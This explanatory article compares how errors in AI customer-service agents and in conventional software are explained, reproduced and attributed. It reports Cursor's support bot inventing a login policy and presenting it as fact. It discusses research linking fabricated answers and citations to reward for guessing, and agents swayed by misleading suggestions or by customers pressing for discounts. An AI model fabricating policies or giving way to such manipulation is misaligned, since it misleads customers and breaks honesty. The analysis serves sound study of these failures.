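# Explaining, correcting and answering for AI errors in customer-facing business systems, compared with conventional software

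## Coded rules and learned models behind customer service

Customer-facing business systems are the programs a company uses to deal with the public. They answer questions, quote prices, take orders, and grant or refuse refunds and credit. For decades companies built them almost entirely as conventional software, whose behaviour follows from readable code written by people or by tools they direct. Many companies now hand part of the work to learned models, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a body of data.

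Both kinds of system make mistakes, but they may differ in whether the company can explain why a mistake happened, show that a repair works, and establish who should answer for it. People expect all of this from conventional software, though they do not always get it. How far learned models allow it is disputed, and depends partly on how companies put their systems together, because the model is seldom the whole system.

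### The parts of a system

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has an agent for customer messages such as a report that a new card has not arrived. An agent here is a language model that acts in several steps and can use tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank built the agent.

Much of the system is conventional software. A database holds the customer's accounts, orders and addresses. Coded rules verify the customer's identity before anything else can access those records, and coded interfaces carry out important actions, such as reissuing a card or changing a payment plan. Nubank's engineers make these actions idempotent, which means that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once. Otherwise, a repeated call from the model could result in the customer receiving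 two cards.

The language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding program picks one, usually with some randomness. The developer, the company that trains the model, first adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text so that the model predicts the next token well. It then trains the model further on examples or ratings of good replies, and nobody writes a rule about refunds into the weights at either stage.

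The company that puts the system in front of its customers, the deployer, often uses another company's model. It steers that model with a system prompt, a set of standing text instructions that come before anything the customer writes. A sample in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) opens by describing the model as "a professional customer service representative", then lists principles and available actions. Nubank uses more elaborate instructions, which its staff write by turning the procedures for human agents into ordered "routines". For a missing card, the routine is to greet the customer, look up delivery data, ask questions suited to the type of address and offer a replacement. Staff version and test these texts much as programmers version and test code. But the model receives the routine as text, and nothing in the text itself forces the output to follow it.

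A general-purpose model also lacks most of what a company knows about its own business. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that this knowledge was not in the training data. Deployers therefore add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question in the company's documents and adds them to the model's input. The deployed system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) searches its help articles by both matching words and comparing meanings, then adds customer data it has permission to use and the results of coded business rules.

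With retrieval, some of the company's rules move from code into prose. The test bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) contains 698 documents for a fictional bank, including a protocol for credit card retention: check eligibility, check for past abuse, find out why the customer is unhappy, then make a suitable offer. A programmer would once have coded these steps as a series of branches. Here the model has to find the right document and apply it, which is difficult. *Learning on the Job* reported that the best published results on these banking tasks were around 25% success in a single attempt, and only about 40% when the necessary documents were placed directly in the prompt. A task counted as a success only if the database ended in the correct state.

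Tools connect the model to the records. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request for a tool, code runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply or passes the customer to a human. Some tools only read data, while others make changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a retail test system in which one tool looks up an order and another processes a refund. Nubank's engineers keep fixed sequences in code where they can. If an answer needs the carrier's tracking status and then the bank's own order record, a single coded tool fetches both, so the model cannot request them in the wrong order. The bank also logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call.

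The filters that check a system's output may be coded rules or additional learned models. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a script rejects any supporting quotation that does not match its source article word for word. This guarantees that the quotation is real, but not that the advice based on it is right.

Decisions on credit and fraud often come from a scoring model and a coded rule that are separate from the chatbot. The model, trained on records of past customers, takes a fixed list of facts (income, payment history, the size of a transaction) and outputs a number, such as an estimated probability of default. The rule compares that number with a threshold the company has chosen. The chatbot may only pass on the result, and it has no information about the reasons unless someone builds a way to supply them.

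| Part | Who usually builds it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases, coded rules, tools | The deployer or its software suppliers | Programmers with access to the code, who can read it line by line |
| Language model | The developer | The developer alone, if it keeps the weights private; anyone, if it publishes them, though what they find is numbers and not instructions |
| System prompt and routines | The deployer | The deployer's staff; customers seldom see them |
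| Documents for retrieval | The deployer's editors | The deployer's staff, and customers where the company publishes them |
| Filters | The deployer or the developer | Whoever holds the code; a learned filter is as hard to read as any other learned model |
| Scoring model | The deployer, or an outside vendor | Its builder; a short formula is readable, a large model much less so |

The division of labour between coded rules and learned models varies. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech runs support for a customer referral programme. To control its costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier's model, the company took Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Qwen team, and trained it further in-house on 4,270 past support conversations. T-Tech's editors and developers maintained a knowledge base of 12 files and gave the agent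 seven read-only tools.

T-Tech's engineers could not type the behaviour they wanted into the weights. They wrote a formula that scored each reply, and training shifted the weights towards replies that scored well. The core of the formula is

score = p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p measures how far the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the reply's factual claims, and c measures how much the reply covers of what a human operator had told the customer, counting only claims that T-Tech could verify. A fully supported reply that covers none of the operator's points scores 0.3. One that covers all of them but has support for only half its own claims scores 0.5. Further terms reward searching the documents and penalise breaches of the response rules. All of this specifies what a good reply looks like and leaves the training process to find weights that produce one.

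Before training, a judging model flagged 68.6% of the agent's text answers as unsupported, distorted or in breach of a rule. Automated rewriting of the prompt reduced that only to 58.6%, while the final round of training reduced it to 8.6%. T-Tech then compared the agent with its existing bot, which followed fixed procedures, in a randomised trial with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Human experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's reviewed conversations and 25.9% of the older bot's. On this narrow task, the learned model erred less often than the coded rules, but the trial did not measure whether the owner of either system could explain its errors.

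### The Cursor logouts

An incident from April 2025 involved one error of each kind. Cursor, a coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, began logging users out when they switched between devices. A user who asked support about it got an email from "Sam". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes more of the email, which described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

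There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The email was a hallucination, the industry's usual term for a fluent but false statement from a language model. An Air Canada chatbot had earlier misinformed a customer about refunds in much the same way. Word spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, wrote on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

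The logouts were real. In the same post, which NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* reproduces, Truell mentioned a recent change to the security of sessions (a session is the server's record that a particular device has logged in) and said the company was checking whether it had caused the problem. The company later traced the logouts to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two or more operations finishes first, because the programmer has not set the order. Truell explained on Hacker News that on very slow connections the race created surplus sessions, which crowded out the genuine ones, and that the company had released a fix.

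| | The logouts | The invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| What customers met with | Lost sessions when changing device | An email presenting the logouts as a deliberate rule |
| What the company said about the cause | A race condition in the handling of sessions, on slow connections | An incorrect response from an AI support bot |
| What it did about the error | Changed the code | Labelled AI-generated support replies |
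| What it offered those affected | The repaired login | An apology and a refund |

Among the entries on the cause, "race condition" names a mechanism, and a programmer who knows it can predict when the logouts will occur and what change should stop them. "Incorrect response" only restates what went wrong, without explaining why the bot produced a policy at all, or why that one. Goldman quotes Amiram Shachar, head of the security company Upwind, who says that without the right constraints, AI fills gaps with unsupported information. That explanation is plausible here, but it would fit almost any fabricated answer equally well.

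The code change addressed the cause of the logouts, but the label doesn't make the AI less likely to invent another policy. The label is still useful because it shows customers whether a person or an AI wrote the reply.

One incident can establish only so much. Anysphere may have found out more about Sam's email than it published, and it may have changed the system prompt or the documents without announcing it. Outsiders cannot check, since they do not know whose model it was. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database lists the developer as unknown. The company continued to use AI for support. In December 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported Truell's statement that such a system handled 80% of the company's own employees' support tickets.

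### Five claims about the difference

Boyd Kane's 2025 essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* generalizes this sort of contrast. Kane argues that the public has learned sound lessons about bugs from conventional software but is wrong to apply them to AI. The essay lists five beliefs that Kane considers true of ordinary programs but false of systems like ChatGPT.

The first concerns where faults lie, meaning the defects inside a system that make it behave wrongly. In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code, and even hundreds of thousands of lines of code take up only about 50 megabytes. In a learned model, Kane claims, the fault usually lies in the training data, and in the combined effect of large parts of it rather than in any single bad item. The data is also too large for anyone to read in full. FineWeb, a popular dataset, has about 11.25 trillion words, which would take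 a person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

Kane therefore argues that analysis cannot locate the fault when a model makes a mistake. Skilled people can read a conventional program, trace the events that led to a mistake and work out why it happened. With a model, they can only make good guesses about which data were responsible, and in practice researchers rarely try. Instead, they add more data to counteract the behaviour or start again with a cleaner set. Kane grants that Anthropic, which develops such models, is doing good work on why models behave as they do, but says the resulting knowledge has significant gaps.

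Kane also argues that fixes to AI systems do not reliably hold. In conventional software, a fixed bug stays fixed, so patient work makes a program steadily better, but a retrained model may behave well on every prompt the developer tests and still misbehave on one that nobody thought of. In a footnote, Kane asks whether readers are writing tests to prevent regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and fail after it, so keeping bugs fixed in conventional software takes some effort too. Kane also contrasts AI with software that has grown reliable with age, and clarified in the Hacker News discussion that code that has spent 20 years in production has fewer bugs than code that has been around for 20 minutes.

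The fourth claim is that the same input may not give the same output. Kane concedes that a model given exactly the same prompt will technically respond in exactly the same way. In practice, though, tiny changes, such as an added question mark or a missing capital letter, can alter the answer dramatically, and most AI companies deliberately add some variation so that replies sound less robotic.

The last point concerns specifications, which state what a system must do. For conventional software these can be very concrete. *AI Is Not Software*, an essay that draws a similar distinction, describes how programmers write test cases in advance and treat a program that fails even one as incorrect. Kane accepts that developers can get a model to meet narrow, testable requirements, such as speaking English or writing code. But the essay claims they cannot guarantee its behaviour across every possible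 prompt, such as that it will never tell a user to commit a crime. Developers also do not know in advance everything a model will be able to do, and members of the public have discovered abilities months after a release.

Kane's essay is about the leading language models of 2025 and uses loose language for non-technical readers. Kane says its "sweeping statements" about ordinary software mostly hold, but break down for distributed systems (programs spread over several computers that communicate across a network), for parallel code (programs that do several things at once), and where software interacts in complex ways with human processes. These exceptions matter for customer service, where most systems are distributed and many pass work back and forth with staff. They also cover the Cursor logouts, because race conditions are a typical fault of parallel and distributed code and can make the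 same login succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

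## What counts as an error

In everyday speech, "error" can mean a programmer's slip, the wrong value it leaves in a computer's memory or the wrong bill a customer receives. Engineers distinguish between these. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three widely used terms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error, in this narrower sense, is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or judged cause, of that state.

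Suppose a shop accepts returns up to and including the thirtieth day, but a programmer writes "fewer than 30 days" in the refund code. This fault lies dormant until someone returns a jacket on day 30. The code then sets the variable "eligible" to false, which is the internal error. If a later check resets it to true, the customer never notices. Otherwise the shop refuses the refund, which is the failure. A component's failure can in turn act as a fault in any larger system that relies on it.

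The refusal is a failure only because the shop's policy includes day 30. If the policy were "fewer than 30 days", the same code and the same refusal would be correct. The whole chain therefore depends on a specification, or at least an intention that someone could have written down as one. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what people mean the system to do, even where the written specification differs. Code that follows its specification exactly can therefore still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They accept that people may recognise this only afterwards, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

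### Wrong answers from working parts

Now suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the customer that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. Every component still worked as designed. The processor multiplied the weights correctly, the sampling code picked each token correctly, and the training program had reduced the mismatch between the model's predictions and its training data.

This can happen because nobody gave the model the returns policy in a form it must follow. Developers specify a model's behaviour through examples and a score, which only approximate what a deployer wants. For example, the core of T-Tech's formula could give a half-supported reply a higher score than a fully supported one if the half-supported reply covered more of what the human operator had said.

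The deployer supplies its policy later, as prose in the system prompt or in retrieved documents. Prose can serve as a specification, since a person can compare a reply with it, but it often leaves questions open. For example, a policy of taking back "unworn" shoes leaves open whether a pair tried on once at home qualifies. A programmer would have to settle this, knowingly or not, before the refund code could run, but a model can answer even if no one at the company has settled it. There may then be no fact about whether the answer was right.

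Where the policy is clear, the 60-day answer is a failure, but the fault is harder to locate. Investigators could attribute the failure to the weights, the training score, a missing document, or the decision to let a model answer without a check. Changing any of these might have prevented the failure, and different companies often control them.

### Why models fabricate answers

The most influential recent account of fabricated answers is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which develops such models. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

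Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − V/E − δ

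where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training data. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. So if a model cannot sort true birthdays from false ones, it will generate false ones, even if every statement in the training data was true.

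A model can learn spelling from patterns in other examples, but it can't work out someone's birthday that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be expected to fabricate answers on at least 20% of them. A small shop's returns policy is probably just as arbitrary and as rare in the training data. Retrieval can supply the missing fact, but if the search program doesn't find the right page, the model again has little basis for an answer.

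Later training could teach the model to output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is lower than the 0 points for abstaining.

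The same group tested the scoring argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using four leading models from late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so the model would score worse on an ordinary leaderboard. But with one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same reversal. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

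This shows that common tests favour guessing, but not that they caused it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer to testing the cause by using 900 questions and saved versions of open models from before and after later training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the later versions but not in the earlier ones. However, the increase was not greatest where fabrication was most tempting, contrary to Naboulsi's prediction. Naboulsi concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, since the models may have just followed the instruction to cite something. A direct test would change the reward during training and compare the results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026)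 partly does this, and reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, still lists randomised comparisons of rewards as missing, and recommends that they count unnecessary abstentions as well as fabrications.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, only continues patterns of text and has no internal basis for telling when it lacks a fact. On this view, rewards change the style of the answers, and only an outside check on the truth can stop fabrication. The claim that models have no such internal basis is hard to reconcile with the findings of Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *The Commit-Abstain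 Circuit*. In ten open models, they compared the strongest tendency to begin an answer with the strongest tendency to begin an abstention, just before the first word of the reply. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time on average. The models therefore had some information about what they could not answer, yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models were fairly small, so these figures may not apply to the largest ones.

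Such signals are imperfect. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as published methods do. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Fabrication is not inevitable, as OpenAI says, because a model can abstain, but a support bot that abstains this often sends many answerable questions to human staff.

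Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt, and reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence. This makes sense for advice, where "Probably 30 days, but please check the returns page" does less harm than a flat "60 days". It does not help much with actions such as refunds, which a system either issues or does not.

### Four disputed cases

These definitions help when people disagree about whether something went wrong, or where it went wrong. The verdicts below are about engineering faults, not about who owes the customer money.

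A bot accurately quotes a policy page, but the company changed the policy last month and nobody updated the page. The service failed because the customer received wrong information, even though the model worked correctly. The deployer's staff are at fault, and a conventional search box would have shown the customer the same page. If an up-to-date page also existed and the search program ranked the old one higher, the fault lies in retrieval, which is usually still the deployer's responsibility.

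An invented policy, like the one Cursor's support bot described, is a failure on any reading of the company's rules. It usually involves two faults, one by the developer and one by the deployer. The developer trained a model that gives confident answers when it has no basis for them, and the deployer passed the answer to a customer without a check that would have caught it. Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components may arrive with known faults, and they also count bad trade-offs made to save money as faults. A deployer that knows models fabricate and omits the check to save money fits that description. The deployer bears more of the responsibility if it instructed the model in the system prompt always to give an answer.

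If two customers ask the same question and get different answers when the policy allows only one, at least one customer received a wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure inconsistent when some users see it differently from others, or do not see it at all. The cause may be random sampling, a small difference in wording, or a search that returned different documents. The mistake lies with whoever chose to apply a fixed rule using a process whose answers vary, normally the deployer. But if the policy lets staff offer anything from 5% to 15% as a goodwill gesture, both answers may be correct. The difference is then a fault only if the company also intended to treat similar customers alike, an intention many companies have never written down.

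The hardest of the four cases is a discount that a customer talks the agent into giving. Avižienis and colleagues treat harmful input from outside as an external fault, which can usually do damage only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, lets it in. If the policy forbids the discount and the agent's discount tool accepts any figure, the vulnerability is the missing limit in the tool, which is conventional code and belongs to the deployer. A model that gives in too easily is a second vulnerability, which belongs partly to the developer. If the policy allows bargaining to keep a customer, however, the discount is not a failure.

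Some models do give way easily. In *XYEval* (2026), researchers added misleading suggestions to simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 90% to 52%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 86% to 64%. On telephone support, Claude's score rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.7%. The tests covered bad advice in general, not haggling specifically, but they suggest that a deployer should not rely on the model alone to keep to a price.

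### Faults in the code around the model

In most of these cases, at least one fault lay outside the model. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how common this is. They read 4,341 posts and pieces of code about language-model agents and classified 1,268 of them. The table gives the distribution for Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help, and GitHub, where they store and repair code.

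| Kind of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: missing or wrong steps in the program | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Libraries and interfaces to other programs, such as conflicting versions | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration: wrong settings | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong inputs to a function | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Initialization: values not set up properly before use | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Prompts | 6.3% | 5.6% |
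| The model itself | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Reading the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Missing modules, unavailable services, too little computing power | 10.8% | 11.1% |

The first five rows describe faults familiar from conventional software. Together they make up about 73% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 80% on GitHub. In principle, programmers can find and repair them in the usual way, even though the product is an "AI agent".

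The study is good evidence that agents contain many ordinary bugs, but it provides little evidence about how often models fabricate, and it does not show that models cause only 2–6% of what goes wrong for customers. It counted problems that programmers noticed and wrote about, and on both sites the most common effect was a crash, which is hard to miss. The researchers discarded Stack Overflow posts with little or no code, and found GitHub repairs partly by searching for the word "fix". Such a sample would seldom include a fluent false answer to a customer. The category for the model is also narrow. It covers requests for something the model cannot do, such as asking a chat model to draw a picture, and has no obvious place for an invented refund rule.

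### Errors as rates

The refund code with the day-30 fault refuses every customer on day 30. A learned model may handle the same request correctly nine times out of ten, so it makes more sense to ask how often it fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the attempts are independent, the probability that eight customers with identical requests all get the right result is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A company that promises equal treatment would therefore break that promise to more than half of such groups.

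The best-known tests of this are the τ-bench family, which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in 2024. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while using tools to look up and change records. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as cancellations and exchanges, set in a fictional shop with 1,000 orders. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. As *CAST* (2026) describes, researchers estimate it by running each task n times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If the agent solves a task in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 50%.

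Agents with the same 90% average can fail in very different ways. One agent might succeed nine times in ten on every task, which gives a pass⁸ of 43%. Another might always solve nine tasks in ten and never solve the rest, which gives a pass⁸ of 90%. Any other mixture with the same average falls between the two. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures this difference by dividing the score for repeated success by the average score, which gives about 0.48 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The second agent behaves more like conventional software with a bug, because the company can learn which requests to keep away from it, whereas the first could fail on any request.

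Scores on the older tasks are now high. Without misleading suggestions, the five models in *XYEval* scored 84–90% on airline tasks, 81–90% on retail and 88–97% on telephone support. The document-based banking tasks remain harder, but scores are rising quickly. *Learning on the Job* reported a best single-attempt score of about 25%. Sierra later put the remaining headroom at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score near 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. At that average, the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 0.5% to 51%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks.

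These figures do not translate directly into error rates for real customers, because the failures customers encounter are often not independent. If eight people ask about the same outdated page, all eight may get the same wrong answer. The benchmarks also have specification faults. *J-tau* (2026) notes that even after revision, τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single fixed correct outcome, so an agent that fails one of these may have done nothing wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* therefore scores agents on a curated subset of the airline tasks. Conversely, the banking tasks count as solved when the database ends in the correct state, so an agent could invent a policy in conversation and still pass if it left the records correct.

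## Reproducing an error and finding the step that caused it

Before anyone can say that a fault lies in retrieval or in the model, someone has to establish its cause. Programmers have a routine for this in conventional software. Suppose an online shop refunds the wrong total on an order of 40 items.

The programmer first reproduces the failure by entering the same order into a test copy of the system and checking that the same wrong total appears. Then they shrink the input. They delete half the items and try again, keeping whichever half still fails, until only a discounted shirt and a gift card remain. Delta debugging, an automated version of this, also handles failures that occur only when two items from different halves are present together.

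If the program had crashed, it would have printed a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and the line each had reached. A wrong total doesn't cause a crash, so the programmer pauses the program at chosen lines and inspects the variables until they find the earliest wrong value.

Programmers can also search the history of the code. If the total was right last month and colleagues have made 1,000 changes since, they test the version halfway between. If that version fails, the change that caused the failure is among the first 500, and otherwise it is among the last 500. Each test halves the number of changes left to search, so about ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This search, called bisection, finds the change that made the failure appear, but that change may not contain the fault. For example, adding a new type of gift card may only have exposed a mistake that had been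 in the code for calculating discounts for years.

Finally, the programmer corrects the suspected line and runs the order again. If the total is right with the correction and wrong without it, they have shown by experiment that the line caused the error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, observe that traditional techniques for locating faults assume distinct states, traceable execution and components that mostly behave the same way each time. Conventional software does not always meet these conditions either. If a customer double-clicks, two refund requests can both read the balance before either updates it, but only if they arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. When a programmer adds a line to log the balance, it slows one request slightly and the bug disappears. Programmers call this a heisenbug. The Cursor logouts had a similar cause and occurred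 on very slow connections, so a developer with a fast one might never have seen them. Some tools record the order of events so that programmers can replay it exactly, but the recording slows the program down.

### Why a model's answer may not repeat

With a language model, even reproducing the failure can be difficult, partly because of random sampling. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "60" a probability of 0.1, the program running it will choose "60" about one time in ten. Engineers can remove this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. They can also fix the seed, the number from which the program computes its random choices.

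On a busy server, a model often responds differently to exactly the same prompt, even at temperature zero, although Kane concedes in the essay that it will technically respond in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the variation that remains at temperature zero to rounding.

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The answer depends on the order:

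(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010

Real systems keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the program divides each sum among the processor's cores, and therefore the order of addition. A customer's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though the answer draws nothing from their conversations.

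The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

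Both wordings are correct, but if the rarer one had been a false statement about refunds, an engineer would need about 373 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Bisection also takes more runs. If a failure appears in 10% of runs, the engineer needs about 29 runs of each faulty version to have a 95% chance of catching it, compared with one run for a repeatable bug.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies then matched. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the same approach. A company that runs its own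 model, as T-Tech does, can therefore choose repeatable answers.

Whether a deployer can reproduce an error in a rented model depends partly on the provider. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), two Salesforce researchers, describe sending identical requests with the same seed to a model on an outside company's servers. None of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same reply, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. The sample is very small, and the outside service offered the seed only on a "best-effort" basis and may have silently ignored it.

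Repeatability makes an error easier to study but no less likely. A perfectly repeatable model will give the same wrong answer every time.

### Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

A company that keeps a trace knows what its system did, even if it cannot reproduce the answer. But it may not be able to tell from the trace which step caused the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts a traditional program, which throws an exception at the point of failure, with an agent that fails silently because of a bad decision many steps earlier. For example, an agent might look up the wrong order at step 2, apply the returns policy to it correctly for six steps, and refund the wrong amount.

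Failure attribution means identifying the step or agent that caused a failure. The usual starting point is the Who&When dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors meet this test, they treat the earliest as the cause.

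Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures by hand, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps, showing them the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for naming the step was right only 14.2%. On short logs, showing the whole log at once did worse than choosing a step at random.

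Newer models do better on the same failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the agent responsible in 82.1% of the long logs. The best models found the exact step in 52.4% of short logs and 39.3% of long ones. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test on only 28 logs, so small differences between models mean little.

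Other researchers have built tools around the models. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turn the log into a graph and check each part against a list of rules, one of which is that an action should match the reasoning before it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, try to find the original mistake when its consequences look worse, as they often do. In one log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover. The failed recoveries look more suspicious than the click, so the tool shifts some of the suspicion to the earlier steps they depend on.

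What a company records also affects whether it can find the step that caused an error. If it saves only the messages its customers saw, it loses much of the evidence. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures in a dataset called TraceElephant, which includes the prompts and other inputs to each step as well as the outputs. Their standard method found the right step 30% of the time with the full record, but 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, which contain only outputs, a developer could not reliably find the cause.

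These datasets contain natural failures, which agents produced on their own. Other datasets contain injected failures, where researchers insert a known mistake. Researchers built the largest, Who&When Pro, by adding one error to each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). The table gives the best reported rates for finding the exact step. The tests differ in method and in how much information they provided, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

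| Failures | How they arose | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | Natural | 25.5% in 2025; up to 77.8% in 2026 |
| Who&When, long logs | Natural | 13.8% in 2025; up to 39.3% in 2026 |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 30.3% from the trace; 33.3% with replay |
| AgentErrata, from Bi and colleagues' study | Injected | Up to 54.1% |
| 550 scripted scenarios | Injected | 94.9% |
| Text-game runs in Who&When Pro | Injected | 100% |

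The last two figures are much higher than the rest, but they probably reflect the tests more than the methods. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) obtained the 100% figure with a simple classifier that processed the words of one step at a time, so it could not detect that a step contradicted an earlier one. It succeeded because the injected steps were worded differently from the others. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, identified the right step only 58.8% of the time.

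In another dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Xu and Gao caution that the two kinds of failure came largely from different types of task, which may explain part of the gap.

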